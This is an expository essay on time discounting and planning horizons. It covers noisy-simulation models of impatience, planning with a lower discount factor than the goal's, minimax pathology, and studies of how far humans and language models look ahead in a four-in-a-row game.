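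Gabaix and Laibson conclude that discounting of this kind "does not have normative import". If someone neglects her pension because she can't picture retirement, her choices don't show that retirement matters less to her, and a government shouldn't give it less weight on her behalf. The conclusion follows easily in the model, which assumes the agent is patient, but it is harder to apply to real people. Gabaix and Laibson accept that blurred foresight can coexist with true time preference, so an observed discount rate may reflect both.

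The agent shouldn't simply stop discounting, even if the discounting reflects no preference. At ten periods in the example, the noise variance equals V. An agent that took its simulation at face value would have an average squared error of 100, compared with 50 if it moved the estimate halfway to zero. It would act more patiently, but on worse estimates. To decide better, it needs more information or computation.

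### When the future looks better than it is

The agent's behavior resembles discounting only when the prior mean is close to zero. Suppose instead that the average event is worth 30, and that a is still 0.1. The agent moves its estimate of an event ten periods away halfway to the average, so on average it values an event worth 20 at 25. It would turn down 24 now to wait for this event. An agent that discounted the future would take the 24, and so would a patient agent that knew the true values.

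Gabaix and Laibson call this anti-discounting. It occurs whenever an event's true value lies between zero and the prior mean. Unpleasant events can even seem pleasant from far enough away. If the average event is worth 1, an event worth −1 seems neutral on average at ten periods' distance and pleasant beyond that. A discount function could only shrink the loss.

They give three reasons to expect a mean near zero. Good and bad events are both common. Choosing one thing usually means giving up another, so the net value of a typical option, such as a job offer, may be zero or less. And people may measure an event's value against what they expected, which makes the average zero by definition. The last reason has a drawback, because the agent would then discount only the difference between an event's value and what it expected. Someone who expects a pleasant retirement would still give that expected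 pleasantness full weight, however far off retirement is. She would underreact only to news that it will be better or worse than she expected.

### Choosing how clearly to look ahead

Gabaix and Laibson also describe an agent that estimates the value of a future event by considering only some of the many parts that contribute to that value. If it considers n of N equally important parts, the event's true value gets an average weight of n/N in the agent's estimate.

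In one version, the agent has a fixed number of computation steps, and following one part of an event through one period of delay takes one step. The agent therefore has to divide its steps between looking further ahead and following more parts. With 100 steps and an event of 20 parts, the weights are as follows.

| Periods ahead | Parts considered | Weight on the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1.00 |
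| 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

Once the agent can no longer consider every part of an event, the weight it gives the event falls in inverse proportion to the delay. An event with 40 parts would get half as much weight at ten periods, so more complicated events look more heavily discounted. This agent still gives a reward at the fiftieth period a tenth of its full weight, whereas an agent with a cut-off at 20 periods would ignore it.

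The agent can also choose how much to think. If each extra bit of thinking takes more effort than the last, and the effort grows in proportion to the delay before an event, doubling the delay can halve the total effort worth spending. It would then be sensible to think less about distant events, though some writers treat this as irrational. But the result depends on how the required effort grows, and Gabaix and Laibson say they have no evidence about this. The agent discounts all future events equally if distance adds nothing to the effort, and exponentially if the effort grows exponentially with distance.

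The psychologists Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, apply the idea of costly effort to the size of a reward. People tend to discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, which a single discount function can't explain. In Gershman and Bhui's model, the agent simulates large rewards more precisely because more is at stake. They measure precision by R, the amount of information that the simulation carries about the reward's value. The best estimate then gives the simulation a weight of

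w = 1 − e^(−2R).

If R were the same for every reward, the weight wouldn't depend on delay or size. Gershman and Bhui assume that R increases with the size of the reward, r, and decreases with the delay, according to

R = ½ × ln(1 + βr/t),

where β measures how strongly larger rewards attract effort. Putting this into the formula for w gives

w = 1/(1 + t/(βr)).

This is again a hyperbola, but its steepness a is now 1/(βr), so a reward ten times as large is discounted a tenth as steeply. If β is 1, the agent values a reward of 15 in ten periods at 9, so it prefers 10 now. If both rewards are ten times as large, it values the later one at about 141 and prefers it to 100 now. A higher β makes the agent more patient and narrows the gap in steepness between large and small rewards. The model also implies that choices become more consistent as rewards grow, if the rewards are large enough and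 the delays short enough.

Gershman and Bhui present the precision as optimal, but they assume the link between reward size and information instead of deriving it by weighing the effort of thinking against its benefits. An agent that did this weighing would also consider whether more thought could change its choice. It would gain little from carefully simulating a reward of 1,000 in ten periods when the alternative is 10 now, yet under Gershman and Bhui's formula, an agent puts the most effort into large rewards like this one.

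They also keep the prior mean at zero, but when they apply the model to experiments, they take the prior variance from the rewards participants saw, all of which were positive. Someone who learned how much those rewards varied would presumably learn their average too. In one experiment, the later rewards averaged about $5, and a prior centred on $5 would make people overvalue later rewards smaller than that.

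Losses are also hard to explain. With a prior mean of zero, a bill of 15 due in ten periods seems like a bill of 7.5, so the agent should want to put it off. But people sometimes dread a future loss and prefer to get it over with. Gershman and Bhui report that the effect of size has been found to reverse for losses, which they acknowledge their model can't explain. A prior mean of zero also implies equally steep discounting of gains and losses, but Chen (2021), in *Cognitive Load and Discounting*, found more impatience for gains than for losses, especially when participants had less attention to spare. A prior mean below zero could produce this difference, because it would pull estimates of gains down towards zero and keep estimates of losses large.

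### Whether a promised sum gets harder to imagine

Most people would find a holiday in ten years harder to picture than one next month. A promised $110 may not get harder to picture as its date gets further away, because the amount and the date are both stated. We still don't know how useful the money will be, since that depends on future prices, income and needs, which are harder to predict further ahead. But someone who can save and borrow can use the interest rate to compare two sums without predicting any of these.

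Impatience over short delays is especially hard to explain. In the model, a person who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow must have an *a* above 0.1 per day. If rewards typically lie about $100 from a prior mean of zero, she would misjudge the value of tomorrow's $110 by at least $32 in a typical simulation. That is a large error about a sum she has just been told, and her needs are unlikely to change much in one day.

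The problem is easier to see in another of Gabaix and Laibson's extensions, in which the agent can use a reward's present value as a guide to its future value. Suppose half the variation in value is permanent and half is temporary, and the simulation of a reward ten periods away has a noise variance equal to V. The agent then gives a weight of 0.43 to the simulation and 0.29 to the present value. If the reward is worth 15 both now and later, the average estimate rises from 7.5 to 10.7, which exceeds the value of an immediate reward worth 10. Relying on the present value can also lead to projection bias, the tendency to assume that future wants will resemble present ones. For instance, a hungry shopper may overestimate how much she will want to eat next week.

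If a reward's value never changes, the agent relies entirely on its current value and doesn't discount. Money comes close to this case over short periods, since $110 will be about as useful tomorrow as it is today. On this account, people should be more patient about stated sums of money than about almost anything else. Yet much of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from questions about stated sums, like those Thaler asked in 1981.

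Gabaix and Laibson could reply that the offer itself is unfamiliar. They cite an experiment in which people were more patient when researchers presented a choice as an investment instead of as money now or money later. But confusion about an offer doesn't have to grow with the delay. If the confusion is the same for every future date, the model predicts the same discount for all later rewards, not a hyperbola in which value keeps falling as the delay grows.

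People might instead be uncertain about the length of the wait, as in a 2021 model by Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber. In that model, a person can know exactly what $110 is worth to her and still respond too weakly to the difference between 8 months and 24. Gabaix and Laibson consider the model a useful explanation of Read's finding that three 8-month waits produce more discounting than one 24-month wait. Their own basic model can't explain that finding, because the weight it gives a reward depends only on how far away the reward is.

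## The view that a planner should discount more than its goal does

A patient agent can sometimes get better results by planning as if it were impatient. This requires two discount factors. The judging factor is part of the goal and determines how much the results are worth. The planning factor is a setting the agent uses to decide what to do. Jiang and colleagues call these the evaluation and guidance discount factors, respectively.

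Suppose the judging factor is 0.99 and every reward is between 0 and 1, so no course of action can be worth more than 100. Which planning factor leads to the choices that are worth the most when judged at 0.99?

### What a short horizon costs when the model is exact

If the agent knows exactly how the world works, planning with a factor below 0.99 or with a cut-off can save computation but can't improve its choices. At 0.99, rewards after the first 100 steps carry 37 per cent of the total weight, so a planner that ignores them can lose up to that share of the largest possible total. It would lose nearly that much by taking a tiny reward now over an option that paid nothing for 100 steps and then 1 at every step for ever.

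Planning with a lower discount factor can lose even more reward. The loss can be up to the difference between the two effective horizons. If the goal's factor is 0.99 and the planning factor is 0.9, the horizons are 100 and 10 steps, so the difference is 90. A planner can actually lose nearly that much. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 at each of the next seven steps and then nothing, while another gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 at every step forever. At a factor of 0.9 they are worth 5.2 and 4.8, so the planner takes the first. At 0.99 they are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so that choice loses 86.4.

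Few problems are this harsh. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) studies which features of a problem limit the loss when the model is accurate. One is how much the agent's situations differ in value. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) restate the resulting bound in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*. If the values of any two situations differ by at most 1 at a planning factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 9 instead of 90. Another feature is how much the agent's choices affect where it goes next. If they have no effect, the agent can always take the largest immediate reward and lose nothing.

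### Why it can help when the agent learned its model from data

Most agents have to estimate how the world works from limited experience. Someone who has driven a shortcut three times without meeting traffic may conclude that it is always clear. A plan for the next year may rely on many more such errors than a plan for today. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible model fits chance patterns in a small sample and then predicts badly. They argue that a lower planning factor makes the planner less flexible.

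One argument for this view relies on counting policies, which are rules that assign an option to every situation. With ten situations and two options in each, there are 1,024 policies. Suppose the agent knows the rewards but not where its options lead. If its planning factor is 0 and there are no ties, only the policy of taking the larger immediate reward everywhere can be best. Raising the factor never rules out a policy that could be best at a lower one. At a high enough factor, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies could be best, unless every situation offers the highest reward.

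Raising the discount factor does not rule out any policy, because a policy that is best in one world at a factor of 0.9 is also best in a slower version of that world at 0.99. In the slower version, the agent stays where it is with a probability of about 91 per cent at each step and otherwise moves as before. A planner with a factor of 0.99 then ranks all policies exactly as the 0.9 planner did in the original world, because the delays offset the higher factor.

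The fewer policies could be best, the fewer chances an estimation error has to make a bad one look good. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the planner loses no more than

(g − γ) / [(1 − g)(1 − γ)] + 2/(1 − γ)² × √[ln(2SAP/δ) / (2n)].

Here g is the judging factor, γ is the planning factor, S is the number of situations and A is the number of options in each. P is the number of policies that could be best, and n is the number of times the agent has sampled each option in each situation. The first term is the loss from a short horizon, which falls to zero as γ approaches g. The second is the loss from model error, which grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more data.

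The proof leaves open how quickly P grows. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated it by generating random worlds with ten situations and two options. The number they found rose gradually, from 1 at a factor of 0 to about 20 at 0.99. With their estimate, a judging factor of 0.99, a confidence of 99 per cent and 100,000 samples of every option in every situation, the formula gives these limits:

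| Planning factor | Cost of short horizon | Cost of model error | Limit on total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.9 | 90.0 | 1.5 | 91.5 |
| 0.95 | 80.0 | 6.0 | 86.0 |
| 0.97 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| 0.98 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0 | 150.1 | 150.1 |

The limit is lowest at a planning factor of about 0.97, where it guarantees only that the planner loses no more than 83 out of a possible 100. That is far too loose for choosing a planning factor. Arumugam and colleagues report that the limit favours the full judging factor above 900,000 samples and a factor of 0 below 50,000. The formula supports the upper figure but not the lower one, because at 50,000 samples it gives a limit of 92 for a factor of 0.9 and 99 for a factor of 0.

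The experiments are more convincing than the bound. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten situations and two options, and evaluated the resulting plans with a discount factor of 0.99. The planner learned each problem from 5, 10, 20 or 50 random walks of ten steps, or between 2.5 and 25 samples per option in each situation. They then tried 11 discount factors for planning on each data set. The best one averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. This relationship held in almost every individual problem. Arumugam and colleagues later reproduced the main result. Actual losses averaged only a few points out of 100.

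These problems probably favour short horizons. Each option leads to one of five situations picked at random from the ten, so a choice soon has little effect on what happens. A discount factor of 0.5 would do much worse in a problem where one early decision determines everything that follows.

An agent can't calculate the best planning discount factor, because it depends on the true model, which the agent doesn't know. Jiang and colleagues suggest cross-validation. The agent plans with part of its data, builds a second model from the rest, and evaluates the plan in that model with a discount factor of 0.99. In their experiment, this performed nearly as well as the best fixed factor at every amount of data. The method can still fail, because a model built from little data can make short-sighted plans look better than they are.

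### Crude values and poor eyesight

Planning with a lower discount factor can also help when the error comes from a crude value function rather than scarce data. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, found a large effect in the video game Tetris. A cleared line counts the same whenever it comes, so the judging factor is 1. Their program cleared about 4,000 lines a game when it planned with a factor of 1, and slightly more than 20,000 with factors between 0.84 and 0.88, which correspond to an effective horizon of only six to eight steps.

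Petrik and Scherrer first tried to explain this with the standard error bounds, but showed that those can overstate the true error a thousandfold when the discount factor is 0.999. Their preferred explanation is that lowering the factor removes more error than reward, because rewards in Tetris are less frequent than errors. The program misjudges the position at every step, but a line takes ten squares and a piece fills four, so it can clear at most one line per 2.5 pieces on average.

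Lowering the discount factor stops working if rewards are much rarer than that. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that it isn't feasible when the true horizon is long and rewards are sparse, as when a robot has to reach a distant goal. At a factor of 0.88, a goal 100 steps away has a weight of about three millionths, so a tiny error in the value estimates would hide it.

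To study agents that can't fully observe their situation, Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten situations each and merged some of the situations so that the agent couldn't tell them apart. Each problem has a discount factor above which the best policy no longer changes, and this threshold tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer situations. When all ten looked the same, a discount factor of 0 was enough. But that follows from the set-up, because in a model with only one situation, no action can lead to a better one. An agent that can't observe its situation can still have reason to care where its actions lead.

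They also trained programs to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate readings, the longest horizon they tried, a discount factor of 0.98, did best. With moderate noise, shorter horizons could do better, and with heavy noise no program learned the task. Noise both hides the true state of the cart and pole and makes learning harder, so the experiment doesn't show which of these effects favours a shorter horizon.

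### A lower factor as a form of doubt

A planner that uses a discount factor of 0.9 when its goal uses 0.99 doesn't necessarily value the future less. According to *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it chooses the same policy as a planner that uses 0.99 but allows for errors in its model by assuming about a 9 per cent chance, at each step, of moving to a random state whatever it does. That chance adds the same amount to the value of every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. Only the remaining 91 per cent does, which makes the effective discount factor 0.91 × 0.99, or about 0.9.

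| Planning factor | Equivalent chance of a random jump per step, with a factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 49% |

This is as-if discounting, much like that of the robot that may break down, except that the jumps represent mistakes in the planner's model and need not happen. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a related result for agents that must learn from a fixed set of data. It shows that a lower discount factor gives the same values as assuming the worst over a set of possible models.

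An agent with relevant experience can do better than doubting everything equally. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that faces a series of related tasks. For each new task, the agent combines data from that task with the average of what it learned in earlier ones. In the paper's illustration, giving more weight to accurate prior knowledge lowered the loss and raised the best planning factor, even with the same amount of data from the new task. Such an agent should therefore plan further ahead as it completes more tasks.

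*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows another equivalence, for programs that learn values by temporal-difference learning. These programs repeatedly adjust the value estimate for one situation towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 has the same effect as keeping it at 0.99, scaling the rewards up by 10 per cent, adding a penalty of 5 per cent of the square of each value estimate, and making smaller adjustments at each step. The penalty keeps the program from relying on a few very high estimates.

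In small grid worlds, a lower discount factor helped most when data was scarce and spread evenly over situations. A standard statistical penalty on large estimates did about as well. Amit and colleagues also point out that the penalty applies each time the program visits a situation, so it does the least for rarely seen situations, where the program knows least.

Arumugam and colleagues got almost the same benefit without changing the discount factor. Their planner evaluated plans as if it would sometimes act at random, which made it less likely to choose elaborate ones. A moderate amount of assumed randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as data increased. So discounting is one of several ways to stop a planner from relying on long chains of doubtful predictions.

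As with Gabaix and Laibson's agent, better information should make such a planner act more patiently, whereas it wouldn't change a pure time preference.

### Serving the long run with a short plan

A single planning factor shortens the horizon everywhere, even where the model is accurate. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lets the horizon vary from one situation to another. Its program compares its predictions with what happened and learns how much error builds up from each situation over one step, two steps and so on. It then averages forecasts of different lengths, with weights proportional to e^(−error/τ), where τ sets how much error it tolerates. If forecasts range from zero to three steps, their average length is 1.5 steps when the model is perfect and about 0.5 when the error grows by τ at every step.

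The program relies on a learned value function beyond the end of each forecast, as Woodford's households do. Xiao and colleagues tested the program in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. It outperformed a program that learned without a model and one that used a fixed forecast length. The fixed-length program's value estimates never converged.

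Matching the horizon to the model's accuracy can have only limited benefit. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) tested these methods with a perfect model and found that they didn't need significantly less experience to learn than with a less accurate one. Changing the discount factor didn't alter this result. Something other than model error must be limiting them.

In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) keep the low planning factor and change the rewards. In one of their examples, going left gives a reward of 0.5 twice, while going right gives 0 and then 2. A planner with a factor below one third goes left and gets a total of 1 instead of 2. If its factor is 0.2, multiplying the second-step rewards by 5 makes it value left at 1 and right at 2, so it goes right. Tessler and Mannor prove that for any factor above 0, the rewards can be changed so that the planner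 ranks every possible history by its true total.

Cancelling the discount brings back the original difficulty, though. At a factor of 0.9, it would mean multiplying a reward 100 steps away by about 38,000, along with any error in predicting it. A more useful reward would give credit early, for example as soon as the planner turns right. Tessler and Mannor's program learns its rewards by comparing histories it has already seen. On a simulated hopping robot, this improved results for planning factors up to 0.99, but learning remained unstable above that.

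Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) had argued more generally, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, that a limited agent may serve its designer better if its own goal differs from the designer's. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) then showed that, in many kinds of agent, altering the reward can produce any behaviour that a leaf evaluation can, but not vice versa. With either method, the designer or a learning process has to supply the long-run knowledge that the agent doesn't compute for itself.

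### From scarce data to scarce computation

The discussion so far concerns planners with faulty models or values. A chess player who knows the rules perfectly still has too little time to work out everything that follows from them. Jiang and colleagues tested whether their argument also applies to this problem, using a simulated rover that decides which rocks to collect. The planner had an accurate simulator but far too many possible situations to examine them all. It used UCT, a search that runs many simulations from the current situation and concentrates on the options that have done well so far.

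Jiang and colleagues gave the planner 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations and varied the search depth, the maximum length of a simulation, up to 20 steps. In each case, the planner earned the most reward at an intermediate depth, and the best depth rose with the number of simulations. Longer simulations take more computation, so the case for a shorter search would be even stronger if computing time were fixed instead of the number of simulations.

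The likely reason is that an option deep in the tree gets few simulations, just as a rarely visited situation gets little data. Suppose a planner divides 5,000 simulations evenly among ten options at every step. Each option gets 500 at the first step, 50 at the second, 5 at the third and at most one at the fourth. By then the estimates are mostly luck, but the planner still picks the option that looks best and uses its value to evaluate earlier options. With 100,000 simulations, each option would get ten at the fourth step. UCT gives more simulations to promising branches, so it can follow them further before its estimates become this unreliable.

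The theorem doesn't apply to UCT, because it requires the same number of independent samples for every option in every situation, while UCT samples unevenly and never reaches most situations. The result extends to UCT only by analogy, supported by an experiment on one problem. That experiment varied the search depth, not the planning factor, so it is evidence for looking less far ahead and only indirect evidence for giving less weight to later rewards within the search.

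If the analogy holds, it supports part of Tyler's claim that agents become more future-oriented as their resources grow. More computation would justify raising the planning factor but not changing the judging factor.

The analogy is weakest for planners that don't sample. A full-width search through an exact model has no sampling error, although a faulty leaf evaluation can make deeper search play worse in some games. Without such a fault, a planner with limited computation gains nothing by discounting more than its goal does. It searches less far ahead, like the planner that stopped after 100 steps.

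## Whether looking further ahead improves decisions, and whether better-resourced planners do it

Tyler's claim that limited computation makes agents short-sighted depends on the assumptions that looking further ahead improves decisions and that agents with more computation use it to look further ahead. Neither assumption always holds, because in some games a program chooses worse moves the deeper it searches, and agents with more computation may use it for something other than searching deeper.

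### Games in which deeper search plays worse

Shannon's way of working backwards through a game tree is called minimax search. Around 1980, Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied model games in which deeper minimax search leads to worse choices, an effect now called minimax pathology. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pathology*, Beal was surprised to find that the values calculated by searching in his model were somewhat less reliable than the direct estimates they came from.

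A small example in the style of Beal's model shows how this can happen. Every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent, and won otherwise. If 38 per cent of positions are lost at one level of the tree, the same share is lost at every level. The leaf evaluation is wrong for one position in ten, at any depth.

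When the program looks one ply further, it recognises a lost position only if it evaluates both of the next positions correctly, which it does 81 per cent of the time. Its error rate therefore rises from 10 to 19 per cent for lost positions, but falls to 7 per cent for won positions because one good move is enough to win. Over all positions, it rises to about 12 per cent.

Suppose the program must choose between a winning move and a losing one. If it evaluates the two resulting positions directly, it chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time. That falls to 86 per cent with a search of three plies, 81 per cent with five and 75 per cent with seven. Having more moves to check makes a lost position harder to recognise. With 30 moves, the program would misjudge at least one of the 30 resulting positions 96 per cent of the time.

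Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that in an infinite class of very regular game trees, as the search gets deeper without reaching the end of the game, the chance of a correct choice almost always approaches the chance of picking a good move at random. This happens because all the moves increasingly receive the same value, so the program has to guess. In the example, the program assigns the winning and losing moves the same value 18 per cent of the time when it searches one ply deep and 37 per cent of the time at seven.

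Nau then found the effect in a game that Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of squares, each marked 1 or 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, then the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square remains. The player who moves last wins if that square is a 1. The number of 1s left is a reasonable way to evaluate the positions where a search stops, and it becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game. A player who compares the counts in the two halves chooses correctly 67 per cent of the time with ten moves left and 95 per cent with three left. Deeper searches therefore use more accurate estimates, but they still tend to choose worse moves.

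### Why chess mostly escapes

One explanation is that neighbouring chess positions have related values. A single move usually changes little, so a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions. In Pearl's game, the values of two positions at the same level are independent. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) changed only how the board is filled. Each branch of the tree received +1 or −1 at random, and a square became a 1 if the total along the path to it was positive. The table shows how often a player with ten moves left chooses correctly between a winning and a losing move.

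| Plies searched | Pearl's game | Game with related positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 88% |
| 2 | 67% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 93% |
| 6 | 65% | 96% |
| 8 | 58% | 98% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

When positions are related, a won position is more likely to offer several winning moves, so the program can misjudge one of them and still recognise the win. The comparison doesn't fully isolate this effect, because counting 1s also evaluates positions much better in the second game, even without search.

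A second explanation is that chess evaluations are graded. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, built a version of Beal's model in which positions have numerical values instead of being either won or lost. The evaluation's typical error is the same at every depth, and each move changes the true value by a limited amount. Positions a few moves from an undecided one are therefore also close to undecided, while positions further on may be clearly won or lost. If positive values mean White is winning and the typical error is 1, the evaluation has the wrong sign 42 per cent of the time for a position worth 0.2, but only 2 per cent for one worth 2. Deeper search therefore reaches positions where the evaluation is less likely to be wrong about which side is winning. Luštrek found that this is enough to remove the pathology, even if neighbouring positions are otherwise unrelated.

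Working backwards can also reduce errors when values are graded. Suppose two moves have true values that differ by 1, and each estimate has a typical error of 1. The higher estimate then typically differs from the better move's value by only about 0.9, because if the estimate for the better move is too low, the other estimate may be higher and take its place. The pathology returns if the evaluation has only a few possible values, because minimax removes high and low values at each level until only two are left. This happens faster when there are more moves per position.

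A third explanation is that chess games can end early. In Pearl's game, every line of play has the same length, so a search that stops before the end never finds a definite result. A chess search can find a checkmate, whose value is exact. Abramson (1985), in *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, supports this explanation with an evaluation that recognises some forced wins before the end of the game. The pathology disappeared, even though the evaluation recognised fewer such wins than his theory required. Deeper search also helps in the small example. If the program evaluates 30 per cent of positions at every level with certainty and misjudges a tenth of the rest, it chooses correctly 93 per cent of the time at one ply and 97 per cent at seven.

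Chess has all three features, so its good results from deep search don't show which of them matters most.

### What another ply is worth

Chess programs play better when they search deeper. Nau reported that the most successful programs of his time searched as deeply as possible, even if this meant using a faster and less accurate evaluation. Orton, in *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints*, also notes that more computing time per move tends to improve play.

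With 30 moves per position, even ideal alpha-beta pruning needs about 5.5 times as much computation for each extra ply, so doubling the computation adds only about 0.4 of a ply. Even if every ply improved play by the same amount, each further unit of computation would improve play less than the one before.

The benefit of each extra ply can also shrink, because a program that already chooses well has fewer mistakes left to correct. In Nau's game with related positions, searching five plies instead of one raises the share of correct choices by 7 percentage points, while searching eight instead of five adds only 3. How quickly the gains shrink in chess depends on the evaluation and on how often the program already finds the best move.

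Deeper search can also lead to worse decisions when there is no opponent. Luštrek tested a path-finding program on maps from commercial computer games and found that searching deeper often made its results slightly worse. The program searched d steps ahead and then took d steps before searching again, so a shallower search gave it more chances to correct its route. It also learned from experience, and this learning worked best at small depths. Both problems come from how the program used its searches, and they could affect any planner choosing between one long plan and several short ones.

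### How far ahead people look

The best evidence that people look further ahead as they improve comes from a board game that most participants had never played. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a version of noughts and crosses on a board of four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10^16 possible unfinished positions, but its rules take a minute to learn.

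Nobody can observe how many steps ahead a player looks, so the researchers fitted a search program to each person's moves. The program scores a position by a weighted count of patterns, such as three pieces in a row with the fourth square empty. It extends the line of play that looks best for both players, discards moves that seem much worse than the best alternative, and has a fixed chance of stopping after each round of search. It also omits some patterns at random, as a distracted player might. The fitting procedure finds the amount of search, the rate of omissions and the pattern weights that best reproduce the person's choices. Planning depth is the length of the best line in the program's search tree.

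In games between 40 people, the fitted programs predicted 41 per cent of the moves not used to fit them, far more than random guessing would. The programs also predicted how long people thought and where they looked, though less closely.

In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply in all. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 63 per cent against their former selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The quality of their evaluation fell slightly, which lowered their playing strength by about 7 points.

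These players looked further ahead even though they played faster in later sessions. In a separate test, experienced players were better than newcomers at reconstructing the patterns that the program uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice helps people see these patterns more clearly, so they can evaluate more positions per second and search deeper. If so, practice increases a player's effective computing budget without extra time.

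The result also held outside the laboratory. Among 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app who had played at least 100 games, planning depth rose by almost one ply between the first 20 games and the last 20. Their evaluation also improved, perhaps because it started out worse than the laboratory players'.

Another experiment varied thinking time directly, giving thirty people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They looked about 0.6 of a ply further ahead with 20 seconds than with 5, but they did not play better. The fitted programs suggest that people also overlooked more patterns in games with longer time limits, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search.

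The absolute depths are less certain than the changes in depth. The fitted depth is usually between 4 and 6 plies, which is more than players reported and more than earlier studies found in other tasks. The program adds noise at each step of a line, so it plans the later moves only loosely. It also stops at random and often keeps searching after settling on a move, whereas people tend to stop when more thought is unlikely to help. With a more sensible stopping rule, the estimated depth is lower but still rises with experience.

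Quentin Huys and colleagues (2012), cited by van Opheusden and colleagues, found that people plan along several branches but drop unpromising ones. This pruning could make a planner look impatient even if it searches deeply elsewhere. In chess, someone who drops a branch because it starts with a large loss would miss a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate, but would still find an equally long line without such a loss.

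### Search trees in the reasoning of language models

A language model that reasons in words leaves a written record of the moves it considers. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play the same four-in-a-row game against one another. Some developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models with full records, two of which are the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Another language model converted 9,696 records into search trees. When 140 of these trees were compared with trees drawn up by a person, the maximum depth matched in 99 per cent of cases and the whole tree in 75 per cent.

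The deepest line in a model's tree averaged 1.78 plies, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. The figure for people is 4 to 6, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the human figure comes from a program fitted to people's moves, while the models' figure counts only the moves they wrote down. A person asked to write down every line they considered might also produce a shallow tree.

Models with larger trees won more games. The model that played at two levels of effort produced larger trees and won more often at the higher level. This is better evidence than a comparison between different models, but the extra reasoning could also have helped in other ways, such as letting the model read the board more carefully.

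When Chen and colleagues separated breadth from depth, models that considered more first moves won more often, but among models of equal breadth, those that looked further ahead did not. The comparison had only 14 cases, and broader models also tended to search deeper, so it could easily miss a modest benefit from depth.

### Whether the models use what they find

A model can write out a long line of play and then choose its move without using it. To test for this, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each move from the tree the model had written. One method worked backwards through the whole tree by minimax, and the other scored only the position right after each candidate move. The one-step method predicted moves better for every model they tested. When the two methods disagreed and one was right, the one-step method was right 1,236 times and the full-tree method 512 times.

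A third method mixed the score of each position with the value found by looking beyond it. The best weight on deeper positions was close to zero for every model. With a more general way of scoring positions, the best weight was zero for ten of the 13 models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so at least a few models may have made some use of deeper positions.

The short-sighted method takes some account of the future because it counts the opponent's unblocked rows of three, each of which could win the game on the next ply. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often. A player who recognises such a threat can block it without imagining the opponent's reply, so a better evaluation can replace a ply of search.

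Chen and colleagues also deleted selected paragraphs from the reasoning of three models, had each model choose its move again based on the remaining text, and counted how often the move changed.

| Paragraphs deleted | Moves that changed, across the three models |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0–2% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the main rejected move | 0–1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32–60% |
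| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only the player's own next move | 3–5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's reply | 2–4% |

Deleting the written analysis of the chosen move often changes the models' choice. Restoring the paragraphs about the move itself is nearly enough to bring the original choice back, and restoring those about the opponent's replies adds little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models choose mainly by shallow evaluation.

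The test doesn't quite establish that. A paragraph that mentions only the player's own move may contain a verdict such as "this move looks strong", which the model could have reached by looking further ahead. Deleting the deeper analysis but keeping the verdict would then leave the model's choice unchanged, even though the analysis had led to that choice. A better test would replace the deeper analysis with a false line of play before the model reaches its verdict, then let it continue reasoning.

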